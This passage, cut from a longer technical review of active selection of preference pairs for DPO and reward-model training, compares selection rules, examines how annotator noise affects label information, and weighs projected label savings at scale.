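where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the stronger and weaker teacher. A teacher with 70% accuracy has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the true weights, and one with 60% accuracy has 0.31. The difference therefore has a component of 0.28 towards the truth, even if the student is already 80% accurate. The teachers' errors also push the student in wrong directions, but with thousands of features these rarely line up with the student's own errors. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of such teacher pairs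 improve the student.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark gains rose with the delta, measured as the average difference in rating, until it reached about 0.55, and then levelled off. The two datasets that made the trained model worse both paired the 72-billion-parameter model with another strong one, of 32 or 14 billion parameters.

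### How DeltaUCB and double reverse Thompson sampling choose pairs

DeltaQwen requires knowing in advance which model is better. Melikidze and colleagues designed two rules that use the ensemble to find large differences in quality among all 30 responses.

DeltaUCB picks the pair for which one response could most convincingly beat the other:

$$\arg\max_{j \ne j'} \; \sigma\big(\overline r_j - \underline r_{j'}\big)$$

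Here $\overline r_j$ is the upper bound on the score of response $j$, and $\underline r_{j'}$ is the lower bound on the score of response $j'$. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, this usually means choosing the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound.

Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) adds randomness by drawing a plausible score for every response. It takes the response with the highest draw first and the one with the lowest draw second, whereas ordinary double Thompson sampling takes the highest both times. In this pipeline, each draw for that rule can fall anywhere between the response's two bounds and is independent of the draws for other responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead drew a whole ensemble member.

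Suppose a prompt has four responses with these estimated scores:

| Response | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −3 | −4 | −2 |

Infomax compares responses 2 and 3, because both scores are very uncertain and either response could win. Double Thompson sampling compares responses 1 and 2 about nine times in ten. DeltaUCB compares responses 1 and 4, and DRTS does the same almost nine times in ten if it draws scores the way double Thompson sampling does.

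The label for responses 1 and 4 is nearly certain in advance. Even under the pessimistic bounds, response 1 has a 98% chance of winning, so the label can give the ensemble at most 0.13 bits of information. Uncertainty still somewhat influences both new rules, because a response with a wide interval is more likely to have the highest or lowest bound or draw. If the ensemble has overrated such a response, the label can correct the mistake.

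### What each dataset taught

The table gives results for seven of the rules after one pass through the prompts. The DPO gain is the change in the average score on the four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
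| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For DPO, the four rules that select pairs with large quality gaps gained more than twice as much as random choice, while infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 on the DPO average and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. By that standard, infomax was clearly worse than random for DPO, and its lead of 0.019 for reward models was just below the threshold.

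The judge's ratings show how different the selected pairs were:

| Rule | Average rating of winner | Average rating of loser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as intended, but compared them with each other. DRTS found preferred responses that were almost as good and paired them with much worse ones.

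AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about half of the total DPO gain from DRTS. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random choice. The advantage of large gaps therefore does not come only from AlpacaEval 2.

The advantage for reward models is much less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were 0.114 and 0.101, still far above random choice. On RewardBench 2, however, the averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random choice's result in the table. The higher scores in the table may partly reflect tuning, because the researchers chose each ensemble rule's settings from a grid of 12 using these same benchmarks, while random choice has no ensemble to tune.

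### The sixfold saving

The researchers measured the labelling saved by training models on parts of each dataset. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs, so the label-saving factor was at least 6 at the final performance of random choice. Reward models improved more gradually. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, a factor of only 1.5.

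The researchers repeated the comparison on three more prompt sets: 80,000 prompts from Skywork, 140,000 from Skywork and UltraFeedback combined, and 272,000 from Tulu 3. For DPO, DRTS and DeltaUCB again did better than random choice and the dueling-bandit rules. On the Skywork prompts, DRTS gained 0.101, against 0.033 for random choice. For reward models, the original Skywork pairs, which Skywork's developers had curated for that purpose, were still better than any set the pipeline selected from the same prompts.

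They also replaced DPO with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, and SimPO compares the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best rules and reached their highest scores with far fewer pairs than the others. DeltaQwen fell well behind. Random choice did much better than with DPO, but only with large datasets.

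Part of the sixfold figure may therefore arise because DPO learned poorly from the random pairs. In the researchers' stability checks, DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs gained 0.035 on average over five seeds. IPO gained 0.106 and SimPO 0.095, apparently on the same pairs. If the pairs were the same, changing the training method improved the result almost as much as selecting better pairs did, without any new labels. Nearly all of that improvement was on AlpacaEval 2, so it may not extend to mathematics or factual accuracy.

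### Why reward models and language models need different pairs

Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps give a clearer training signal. The DPO gradient makes this easy to quantify. Before training, every margin is zero, so every label has a weight of 0.5. Let $p$ be the probability that the labelled winner really is the better response. A correct label pushes the language model towards the better response, and a wrong one pushes it equally far away. The average push towards the better response is therefore

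$$\tfrac12\,p - \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12\,(2p-1)$$

times the difference between the two responses' gradients. At $p = 0.95$ this is 0.45, and at $p = 0.55$ it is 0.05. If the gradient differences are the same size, one pair with an obvious winner gives as much useful push as nine close ones.

This calculation also applies to a new reward model, because its loss has the same form. But after training, a reward model has to rank responses written by other models, and some of these differ only in a detail. Suppose two fluent answers to a tax question are identical except that one gives the wrong threshold. A label on this pair can teach a reward model to check the threshold, but it does little for a language model that hasn't learned the right figure, and nothing to make its answers clearer or more complete. Comparing a complete answer with a confused one would teach the language model more,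 but a good reward model probably ranks those two correctly already.

DPO can also make both responses in a pair less likely, which makes the language model more likely to write something else. In a reward model, by contrast, lowering both scores equally has no effect on the predictions. Geng and colleagues saw both probabilities fall with the two datasets that made their model worse. They suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour. The pairs from double Thompson sampling could have had the same effect, since even the losing responses averaged 4.58 out of 5.

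DeltaQwen shows the opposite pattern, with the best DPO result in the table and the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity, because every pair comes from the same two language models. A reward model could learn to recognise the larger model's style, which would help little in ranking responses from other sources. A language model can still benefit from moving towards that style and away from the smaller model's, even if it never learns which differences matter.

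The pattern for infomax is the reverse of DeltaQwen's. The table shows infomax's lead over random choice on three prompt sets. Negative numbers mean random choice did better.

| Prompts | DPO | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | −0.030 | +0.019 |
| Skywork | −0.021 | +0.021 |
| Both combined | −0.026 | +0.031 |

Infomax produced slightly better reward models but clearly worse language models each time. The reward-model gains are close to the random variation between runs, and the combined set contains the other two, so this is only weak evidence that uncertain pairs help reward models. Still, it suggests that useless uncertainty estimates were not the only cause of the poor DPO results.

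### Whether the saving comes from information

In a summary for general readers, Melikidze and colleagues say that the pipeline selects the pair "expected to be most informative to label". That description fits infomax better than it fits DRTS and DeltaUCB, the rules that produced the sixfold saving. Those two rules select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and the ensemble can usually predict the winner of such a pair.

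DeltaQwen's results are the strongest evidence that the DPO saving does not depend on information gain. DeltaQwen uses no uncertainty estimates or labels, yet it did at least as well as both new rules with DPO on all three prompt sets in the last table. MaxMin also uses no uncertainty estimates and came close to the new rules, although it needs ratings for all 30 responses. A large difference in quality between the paired responses appears to be enough for DPO, however the developer finds it.

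The ensemble could still be useful where nobody knows which language models write better responses, or the larger model is not reliably better. It also gave more consistent results than DeltaQwen across training methods, but that may be because it selected from all 30 models. To show that its uncertainty estimates help, researchers would need to compare DRTS and DeltaUCB with a rule that simply pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, which none of the nine rules does.

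The pipeline's label counts also leave out the 26 million preference pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, the model that supplies the ensemble's features. Much of the knowledge needed to tell good responses from poor ones was therefore available before the judge labelled any pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB may mainly transfer this knowledge to the language model. If the ensemble can predict the winners reliably, a developer could use its predictions as labels and save even more labelling, as Ji and colleagues did with their model's confident predictions.

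The selected pairs are informative to the language model in a looser sense, because it hasn't yet learned what the ensemble already predicts. But the scores that estimate expected information gain measure how much the reward model would learn from a label, and the DPO results here don't support using those scores to choose a language model's training data.

Infomax's failure here is compatible with its success in Asghari and colleagues' system, which also trained the language model on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the language model trained only on the uncertain pairs.

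## What annotator noise does to the gains

People often disagree on the comparisons that are hardest for a reward model to predict. Selecting these comparisons can therefore fill a dataset with labels that another annotator would have reversed, while random sampling includes contested pairs only as often as they occur in the pool. Many of the experiments described so far largely avoided this problem by using a judge whose labels rarely contradict each other.

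### How often annotators agree

Melo and colleagues report that two annotators typically chose the same response in 60% to 75% of pairs in the older preference datasets. Two annotators choosing at random would agree on 50%. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) therefore recommends measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When two answers are equally common, 60% to 75% agreement is a kappa of 0.2 to 0.5.

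Annotators agree with each other less often than they pick the better response. If each annotator independently picks the better response with the same probability $a$ on every pair, two annotators agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Agreement of 60% to 75% would then mean that 72% to 85% of labels are right.

For more recent datasets, researchers have published other measures of label quality. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets:

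| Dataset | Annotators | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Software of this kind compares each label with a trained model's prediction and can flag minority opinions and labels that the model gets wrong as well as annotator errors, so these percentages are not error rates. Still, the Anthropic data, which Zhao and Jun used to test their greedy rule, appear far noisier than UltraFeedback.

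Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured disagreement by asking 25 people about each item. They collected 31,250 ratings and preferences on responses to open-ended requests, which have many good answers. The preferences often split widely, with high average entropy. With 25 labels, the standard error of the share who prefer the first response is at most 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an even split from a strong preference. A single label can't distinguish them.

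### Carelessness, taste and shared bias

Kraus and Kroll distinguish disagreement caused by mistakes, which can come from inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. The expected mix depends on the task. If two annotators count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, both may have answered carefully. Preference data contains both kinds of disagreement, and we can't tell from a single label whether it reflects a mistake or the annotator's beliefs and experience.

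Annotators can also share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases towards longer answers and towards fluent answers that are wrong. Gleave and Irving describe an early summarisation project that collected 60,000 comparisons and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought labellers under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was a quick sign of accuracy.

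Shared bias raises agreement, so a high agreement rate can be misleading. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which detailed rules produced consistent labels but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Collecting more labels averages out careless errors but doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. Where annotators differ in taste, the average label approaches the share of people who prefer each response. A reward model can learn that share, although no single response will please everyone.

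Query selection can increase the effect of a bias that annotators share. Suppose annotators unknowingly add half a point to the score of the longer response. If the shorter response is 3 points better, its chance of winning falls only from 95% to 92%. If it is 0.3 points better, its chance falls from 57% to 45%, so most labels favour the wrong response. A rule that selects close pairs collects more labels on pairs like the second. Melikidze and colleagues warn that their pipeline may amplify the biases of annotators or judges. Their best rules choose pairs with large gaps in quality, where a small bias should matter less, but those rules rely on a reward model that may already have the same bias.

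### How many bits a noisy label carries

If the two responses are equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right with probability $a$ carries at most $1 - h(a)$ bits about which it is:

| Labels that are right | Agreement between two annotators | Most information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 0.71 bits |
| 85% | 75% | 0.39 bits |
| 80% | 68% | 0.28 bits |
| 70% | 58% | 0.12 bits |
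| 60% | 52% | 0.03 bits |

At 70%, a developer needs more than eight labels to get as much information as one perfect label would give.

The same calculation shows what noise does to an acquisition score. If annotators reverse their answer with probability $\varepsilon$, a predicted preference of $p$ becomes

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

In the earlier example, the four ensemble members' predictions for query B were 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. A flip rate of 20% moves them to 0.26, 0.26, 0.74 and 0.74. The predictions are closer together, so the annotator's answer gives less information about which member is right, and the expected gain falls from 0.53 to 0.17 bits. The table compares this with query C, whose predictions were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

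| Flip rate | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 bits | 0.050 bits |
| 10% | 0.32 bits | 0.028 bits |
| 20% | 0.17 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 30% | 0.075 bits | 0.006 bits |

B remains 10 to 13 times as informative as C at every flip rate. Flips that are equally common on all pairs therefore increase the number of labels needed without changing which pairs are best to label. At a 20% flip rate, selected and random labels each lose about two thirds of their information, so both methods need about three times as many labels and the label-saving factor could stay roughly the same. In practice, the factor may fall because the program has to estimate its uncertainty from the same noisy labels.

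Noise does more harm to selection when it varies between pairs. If annotators flip their answer 40% of the time on B and 5% on C, the gains are 0.019 and 0.038 bits, so C becomes the better choice. Without the flip rates, a program would still score B at 0.53 bits and select it for labelling first.

### Why contested pairs attract queries

Suppose that in a pool of 10,000 pairs, annotators split evenly on 1,000, another 1,000 have a clear winner but concern a subject unfamiliar to the reward model, and the model already predicts the rest. Under random selection, 10% of labels go to the contested pairs. Uncertainty sampling first picks from both uncertain groups, so about half its labels go to contested pairs. As the model learns the unfamiliar subject, its predictions there move away from 50% while those for the contested pairs stay near it, so the contested share of new queries rises towards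 100%.

BALD and infomax avoid this once every ensemble member predicts an even split on the contested pairs, because the members then have nothing to disagree about. Subtracting aleatoric uncertainty works only if the ensemble has already learned where that uncertainty lies, which can go wrong in several ways:

- The ensemble has seen no similar pairs. Its members may then disagree about a contested pair as much as about any other new one. A few labels correct this if the pair resembles others in the pool, but the waste recurs if every contested pair looks new.
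- The members memorise individual labels. After many passes over the data, a member may give a 95% chance to whichever response one annotator happened to choose. Members trained on different labels then disagree by accident, and BALD treats this disagreement as a lack of knowledge.
- The Bradley–Terry model can't represent the noise. Suppose response 1 is better than response 2, which is better than response 3, and annotators press the wrong button 20% of the time. The better response wins 80% of the time in every comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, 80% for each of the first two comparisons implies 94% for response 1 against response 3.

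Existing models seem to be worst at predicting disagreement where it matters most. Jiang and colleagues found that language models, reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on responses that were similar in overall quality but divided annotators. A selection method that relies on such a model may fail to recognise when annotators disagree because of taste.

In a handwritten-digit experiment reported in *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021), BALD and variance selection were both likely to pick mislabelled images, which the paper attributes to those images' large effect on the model. The researchers had created the errors among the first 5,000 or 10,000 images in the pool by changing every label of 0 to 1, every 1 to 2, and so on up to 8. Because the errors followed a fixed rule, they are closer to a shared bias among some annotators than to random carelessness.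 The wrong labels probably kept the model uncertain by contradicting correct labels on similar images, which led to more queries.

### Who supplied the labels in the main studies

The studies in this field fall into three groups by the source of their labels:

| Source of the labels | Studies | Noise in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human choices | Gleave and Irving; Melo and colleagues; Zhao and Jun | Carelessness, taste and shared bias |
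| Random draws from a simulator's preference probabilities | Dwaracherla and colleagues; Asghari and colleagues | Exactly the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes |
| Language-model judges or reward models, with little randomness | Muldrew and colleagues; Mehta and colleagues; Oh and colleagues; Melikidze and colleagues; *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* | Mostly the judge's own consistent bias |

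Google DeepMind's simulated annotators make noisy choices, and the noise grows as two responses get closer in quality. When the scores differ by 0.1, they choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. But the reward model being trained assumes the same relationship between scores and choices, so its description of the noise is correct from the start. The simulator also has one fixed set of preferences and doesn't tire. Because the simulator scores the final model too, any bias it has would count as quality in the results.

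The largest savings come from studies with simulated annotators. With human labels, Gleave and Irving found no significant gain, and Melo and colleagues found a factor of about 1.5 on new summaries of the same kind. Annotator noise isn't the only possible cause of the difference, because the studies with human labels also selected from fixed pools. Melo and colleagues chose a fixed pool so that they could use real human feedback, since recorded labels exist only for existing pairs. The Google programs could choose among many newly generated responses, which may explain much of their advantage. Running the same selection method on one pool, first with the recorded labels and then with labels from a simulator trained on them, would separate the effect of noise from that of the pool.

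Consistency also varies widely between AI judges. Before their main experiments, Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its own choice more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. If the inconsistency came from independent random errors, GPT-4's labels would match its usual preference about 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's about 72%, which works out to about 0.70 and 0.15 bits per label. A GPT-4 label would then carry almost five times as much information as a GPT-3.5 label. But with only 50 pairs, the 60% figure has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so GPT-3.5 may have been doing little better than guessing.

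Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 for its consistency, so their gains apply to a very consistent annotator. A high repeat rate also doesn't show that a judge agrees with people, because a judge that always picked the longer response would make the same choice every time.

### Experiments that vary the noise

Few researchers have deliberately varied the noise while comparing selection with random choice, and the clearest experiment doesn't use preference data. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random choice on three tables of measurements, used to recognise malignant breast tumours, sort banknotes into two classes, and pick out gamma rays in telescope data (the MAGIC dataset). Uy trained a simple classifier on 20 correct labels, then added another 100 labels, five at a time, and repeated each comparison 100 times.

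Apart from the 20 starting labels, Uy flipped between 2.5% and 30% of all the labels in the pool on average, in two ways. One gave every label the same chance of being wrong. The other made errors more common on hard cases, with a flip probability for case $i$ of

$$q_i = \rho + \gamma\,(d_i - \bar d)$$

where $\rho$ is the average flip rate across the pool, $d_i$ measures how close a separate model's prediction for the case is to 50%, $\bar d$ is the average of $d_i$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly errors depend on difficulty. Uy kept every flip probability below 45%. If the average difficulty is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, an average flip rate of 15% means about 8% on the easiest cases and 42% on the hardest.

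The results below are in percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), taken over the whole learning curve.

| Dataset | Lead of uncertainty sampling with clean labels | Extra loss of lead when errors concentrate on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 1.77 | 0.84 to 1.26, at flip rates of 2.5% to 20% |
| Banknotes | 1.45 | No clear loss |
| MAGIC | 1.09 | No clear loss |

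On the tumour data, concentrating errors on hard cases reduced uncertainty sampling's lead by an amount equal to about 50% to 70% of its lead with clean labels. Its average lead over the whole curve still remained positive on all three datasets at every flip rate up to 30%. Its worst final result was on the tumour data at a 30% flip rate, where it ended 0.24 points behind random choice, well within the margin of error.

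Uy also tested whether errors on hard cases might do damage because uncertainty sampling collects more wrong labels, or because a wrong label on a hard case does more harm than one elsewhere. To separate these explanations, Uy reran uncertainty sampling with randomly placed errors, at a rate that gave the same final share of wrong labels on average. Where the errors fell made no significant difference on two datasets. On MAGIC, errors concentrated on hard cases were less harmful than random ones, by 1.4 points at a flip rate of 10% and 1.9 points at 15%. The number of wrong labels therefore seems to matter more than where they fall, which would favour checking labels on hard cases over avoiding those cases.

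These results support selection under moderate noise, but they may not carry over to preference data. Each case had one correct answer, so the experiment did not include differences of taste. The classifier also started with 20 correct labels, which protected it from a bad start. Even on clean MAGIC data, the result depended on the measure. Uncertainty sampling finished 1.1 points ahead in balanced accuracy but 2.2 points behind in average precision, which depends on how well the classifier ranks the cases.

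*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) reports less favourable results for uncertainty sampling when the program assigns labellers at random. Uncertainty sampling again picked cases that were harder to label correctly, while random choice spread the budget over easy and hard cases. Choosing for diversity worked well on several datasets when noise was low but did worse at higher noise levels. A method that chose both uncertain cases and the labeller for each one outperformed random choice and uncertainty sampling with randomly assigned labellers on every dataset and under both kinds of noise.

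### Choosing who answers

The same idea appears to help with preference data. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives annotator $j$ a reliability $\beta_j^{(k)}$ on topic $k$, so that someone can be dependable on law and erratic on music:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta_j^{(k)}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\Big)$$

When two responses are nearly tied, the Fisher information in a label is proportional to the square of the annotator's reliability, so one answer from an annotator with reliability 2 gives as much information as four from an annotator with reliability 1. The choice of annotator therefore matters most for the close pairs that many selection methods favour.

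The first test was a simulation with 20 annotators, whose reliabilities varied between 0 and 2, and 1,000 labels. When the program chose one label at a time, the average error in the estimated reward weights was 3.30 with random choice, 2.16 when the program chose only the annotators, 1.48 when it chose only the pairs, and 1.25 when it chose both. The method also remained stable when given reliabilities that were too high.

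They then used PRISM, a public dataset that links each judgement to information about the person who gave it. They built 42,306 comparisons and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. Each method collected up to 5,000 labels to train a linear reward model, which picked the best of two to four responses to each question. The table shows the average human rating of the responses it picked.

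| What the program chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |

Selecting pairs but not annotators did slightly worse than random selection, while selecting both did better by 1.0 and 0.5 rating points. Results on public reward-model benchmarks were similar. Across nine test categories and two batch sizes, selecting both beat random selection in 17 of 18 comparisons, and selecting only pairs did so in 4 of 18. These results fit the concern that informative pairs are often hard to judge, so selecting them helps only if a reliable annotator labels them.

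But the experiment may not have tested real annotators' answers. Each PRISM comparison comes from one person, so no recorded answer would exist if the program assigned it to a different group. The paper describes the labels as random draws from its own preference model, which suggests that at least some were simulated. The method also needs 308 reliability estimates, one for each combination of group and topic. The researchers made these from existing preference data before selection began, and the 5,000 labels don't include that data.

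### Repeated labels, corrected losses and graded answers

A developer can also reduce noise by asking several people about the same pair, but each repeat uses a label that could have gone to a new pair. If labels are right 70% of the time, three labels provide at most this much information:

| Use of three labels | Information about which responses are better |
|---|---|
| One label on each of three unrelated pairs | 0.36 bits |
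| Three labels on one pair, keeping all the votes | 0.31 bits |
| Three labels on one pair, keeping only the majority | 0.25 bits |

Labelling a new pair is slightly better than relabelling the first one if both are equally useful. Relabelling is better when one pair matters much more than the alternatives, which is the situation selection is meant to create. Repeated labels also show whether annotators are split, which helps the program stop selecting pairs that are matters of taste. None of the main selection studies compares repeated labels with new pairs at equal cost.

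Another approach changes the training loss. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists three common methods: removing suspicious labels, replacing each hard label with a less extreme probability, and using a loss that tolerates errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

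Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss for the opposite label. At a flip rate of 20%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label a weight of −0.33. When the loss is averaged over correct and flipped labels, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given. This removes the bias caused by flipped labels but can't restore the information lost to them.

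Selection can make this correction inaccurate, because the formula assumes the same flip rate for every pair. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 20% but annotators flip the labels on 35% of the selected pairs, training with the corrected loss is, on average, like ordinary training on labels that are wrong 25% of the time. The developer would need to measure the flip rate on the selected pairs, for example by relabelling a sample of them.

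Removing suspicious labels could also conflict with query selection. Pan and colleagues' method leaves out labels that contradict those on similar texts. Informative queries often get answers the model did not predict, so a filter may discard some of the labels that selection was meant to find.

Annotators can mark close pairs by grading how much better one response is, which avoids asking more people. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method that treats "significantly better" as a 95% preference and the three weaker grades as 85%, 75% and 65%. If those percentages were accurate, a label would carry about 0.71 bits about which response is better at the strongest grade and about 0.07 at the weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such percentages are arbitrary, and instead learn from the data how large a score difference each grade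 represents.

People may use grades inconsistently even when they agree on the winner, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They propose asking which of two preferences is stronger, which avoids a numerical scale but requires extra judgements. Both groups worked with existing datasets, so it remains unknown how much graded answers would improve the choice of what to label next.

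## What happens with larger models, more labels and real costs

The experiments described so far trained language models of at most nine billion parameters on selected labels, and collected at most a few hundred thousand labels. Commercial developers often train much larger models, and the saving in labels may change with the size of the model or the number of labels collected. Developers also pay for computing, so a method that saves labels does not always save money.

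### Larger models

Melo and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, repeating their experiment on Reddit summaries with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters in place of the original 7 billion. At all three sizes, BAL-PM needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random selection. Plain BALD still saved no labels, so its failure on this dataset was probably not due to a weak base model.

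However, Melo and colleagues kept the base models frozen and used the labels to train only the small networks on top of them. They also compressed the two larger models to 4 bits per parameter. These choices let them use the 140-billion-parameter model on a single A100 GPU, whereas fully fine-tuning even a 7-billion-parameter model takes several. The experiment shows that the saving remains when the features are better, but it doesn't show what happens when the labels are used to train a large language model itself.

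The larger base models also led to much better preference predictions. Developers might therefore save labels by switching to a larger base model, however they choose pairs.

The evidence on language models that do learn from the labels covers only small models. Oh and colleagues found no gain from selection with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they call its effect on models of 70 billion and above an open question. Stronger pretraining might leave even less for selection to improve, but much larger models might also respond to preference training in ways that are hard to predict. Companies may have tested selection at that scale privately.

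Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that larger language models gained less from RLHF. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning improved the average result on three reasoning benchmarks by 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter language model, but by only 1.9% for one with 200 billion. They didn't test query selection, and a lower gain doesn't imply a lower label-saving factor, because it could flatten the curves for both random and selected labels. But a lower gain makes the factor harder to measure, because an error of one percentage point is less than a quarter of the smaller model's gain and more than half of the larger model's.

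A small model can also choose data for a larger one, which reduces the compute needed for selection. Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline used features from a 4-billion-parameter reward model to choose pairs for an 8-billion-parameter language model. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that training data chosen with a small model also improved the training of a large one. This may work less well for scores based on uncertainty. A small reward model may be uncertain about a comparison that a large one can judge easily, and labelling that comparison would then improve the large model little.

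Commercial pipelines also update their models less often. A project that collects 200,000 labels in weekly deliveries over six weeks would receive about 33,000 at a time. This is closer to the 25,600-label blocks of Asghari and colleagues' periodic method than to the 64-label batches of their online system. They did not test infomax with such infrequent updates, so the saving in a weekly pipeline is unknown.

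### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues expect their online system to need a million labels to match offline training on a billion. They base this projection on the fitted win-rate curves described earlier, $w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12(n/a)^{-b}$. For two such curves, the label-saving factor is proportional to $n_1^{\,b_1/b_0-1}$, where $n_1$ is the number of online labels and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the offline and online exponents.

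The ratio of the exponents follows from the two published gains. Going from 20,000 labels to a million multiplies the labels by 50, while the factor rises from about 10 to 1,000, or by 100:

$$50^{\,b_1/b_0-1} = 100 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{b_1}{b_0} = 1 + \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 50} \approx 2.2$$

With this ratio, every doubling of the online labels has to match a 4.5-fold increase in the offline labels. The table shows such curves, with invented values of $a_0 = 1{,}000$ and $b_0 = 0.1$ for offline training and online values chosen to give the two published gains.

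| Labels | Offline win rate | Online win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 62.9% | 70.6% |
| 200,000 | 70.6% | 82.2% |
| 1 million | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| 1 billion | 87.4% | 97.2% |

The offline data end at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000-fold and is very sensitive to its exponent. If the curve still passes through its measured win rate at 200,000 labels but its true exponent is 10% higher than the fitted one, the projected factor falls from 1,000 to about 460. If the exponent is 10% lower, the factor rises to about 2,600. These figures hold whatever the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ are.

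The formula also assumes that both methods would reach a 100% win rate with enough labels. That is unlikely, because the original model already answers some prompts as well as possible. If a prompt asks only whether a remark is positive or negative, and the original model gives the right answer in the right form, a trained model can at best tie, which counts as 50%. If a tenth of the test prompts are like this, the win rate can't exceed 95%. Offline training may have a lower ceiling, because its reward model learns only from the original model's responses. If that ceiling is below the online system's win rate at a million labels, no number of offline labels would match it, and the factor has no finite value.

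Even if the projection is right, nobody would actually save that much money. At $1 per label, no developer would spend a billion dollars on a billion labels to reach a win rate that a million would provide. It is more useful to predict the difference in quality at an affordable number of labels, which is 12.5 percentage points at a million labels in the invented example.

The projection also doesn't show how much of the growth comes from choosing informative pairs. Online training with random pairs might have the same exponent as infomax, in which case all the growth would come from online training and the factor for selection alone would stay constant.

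### Whether standard training stops improving

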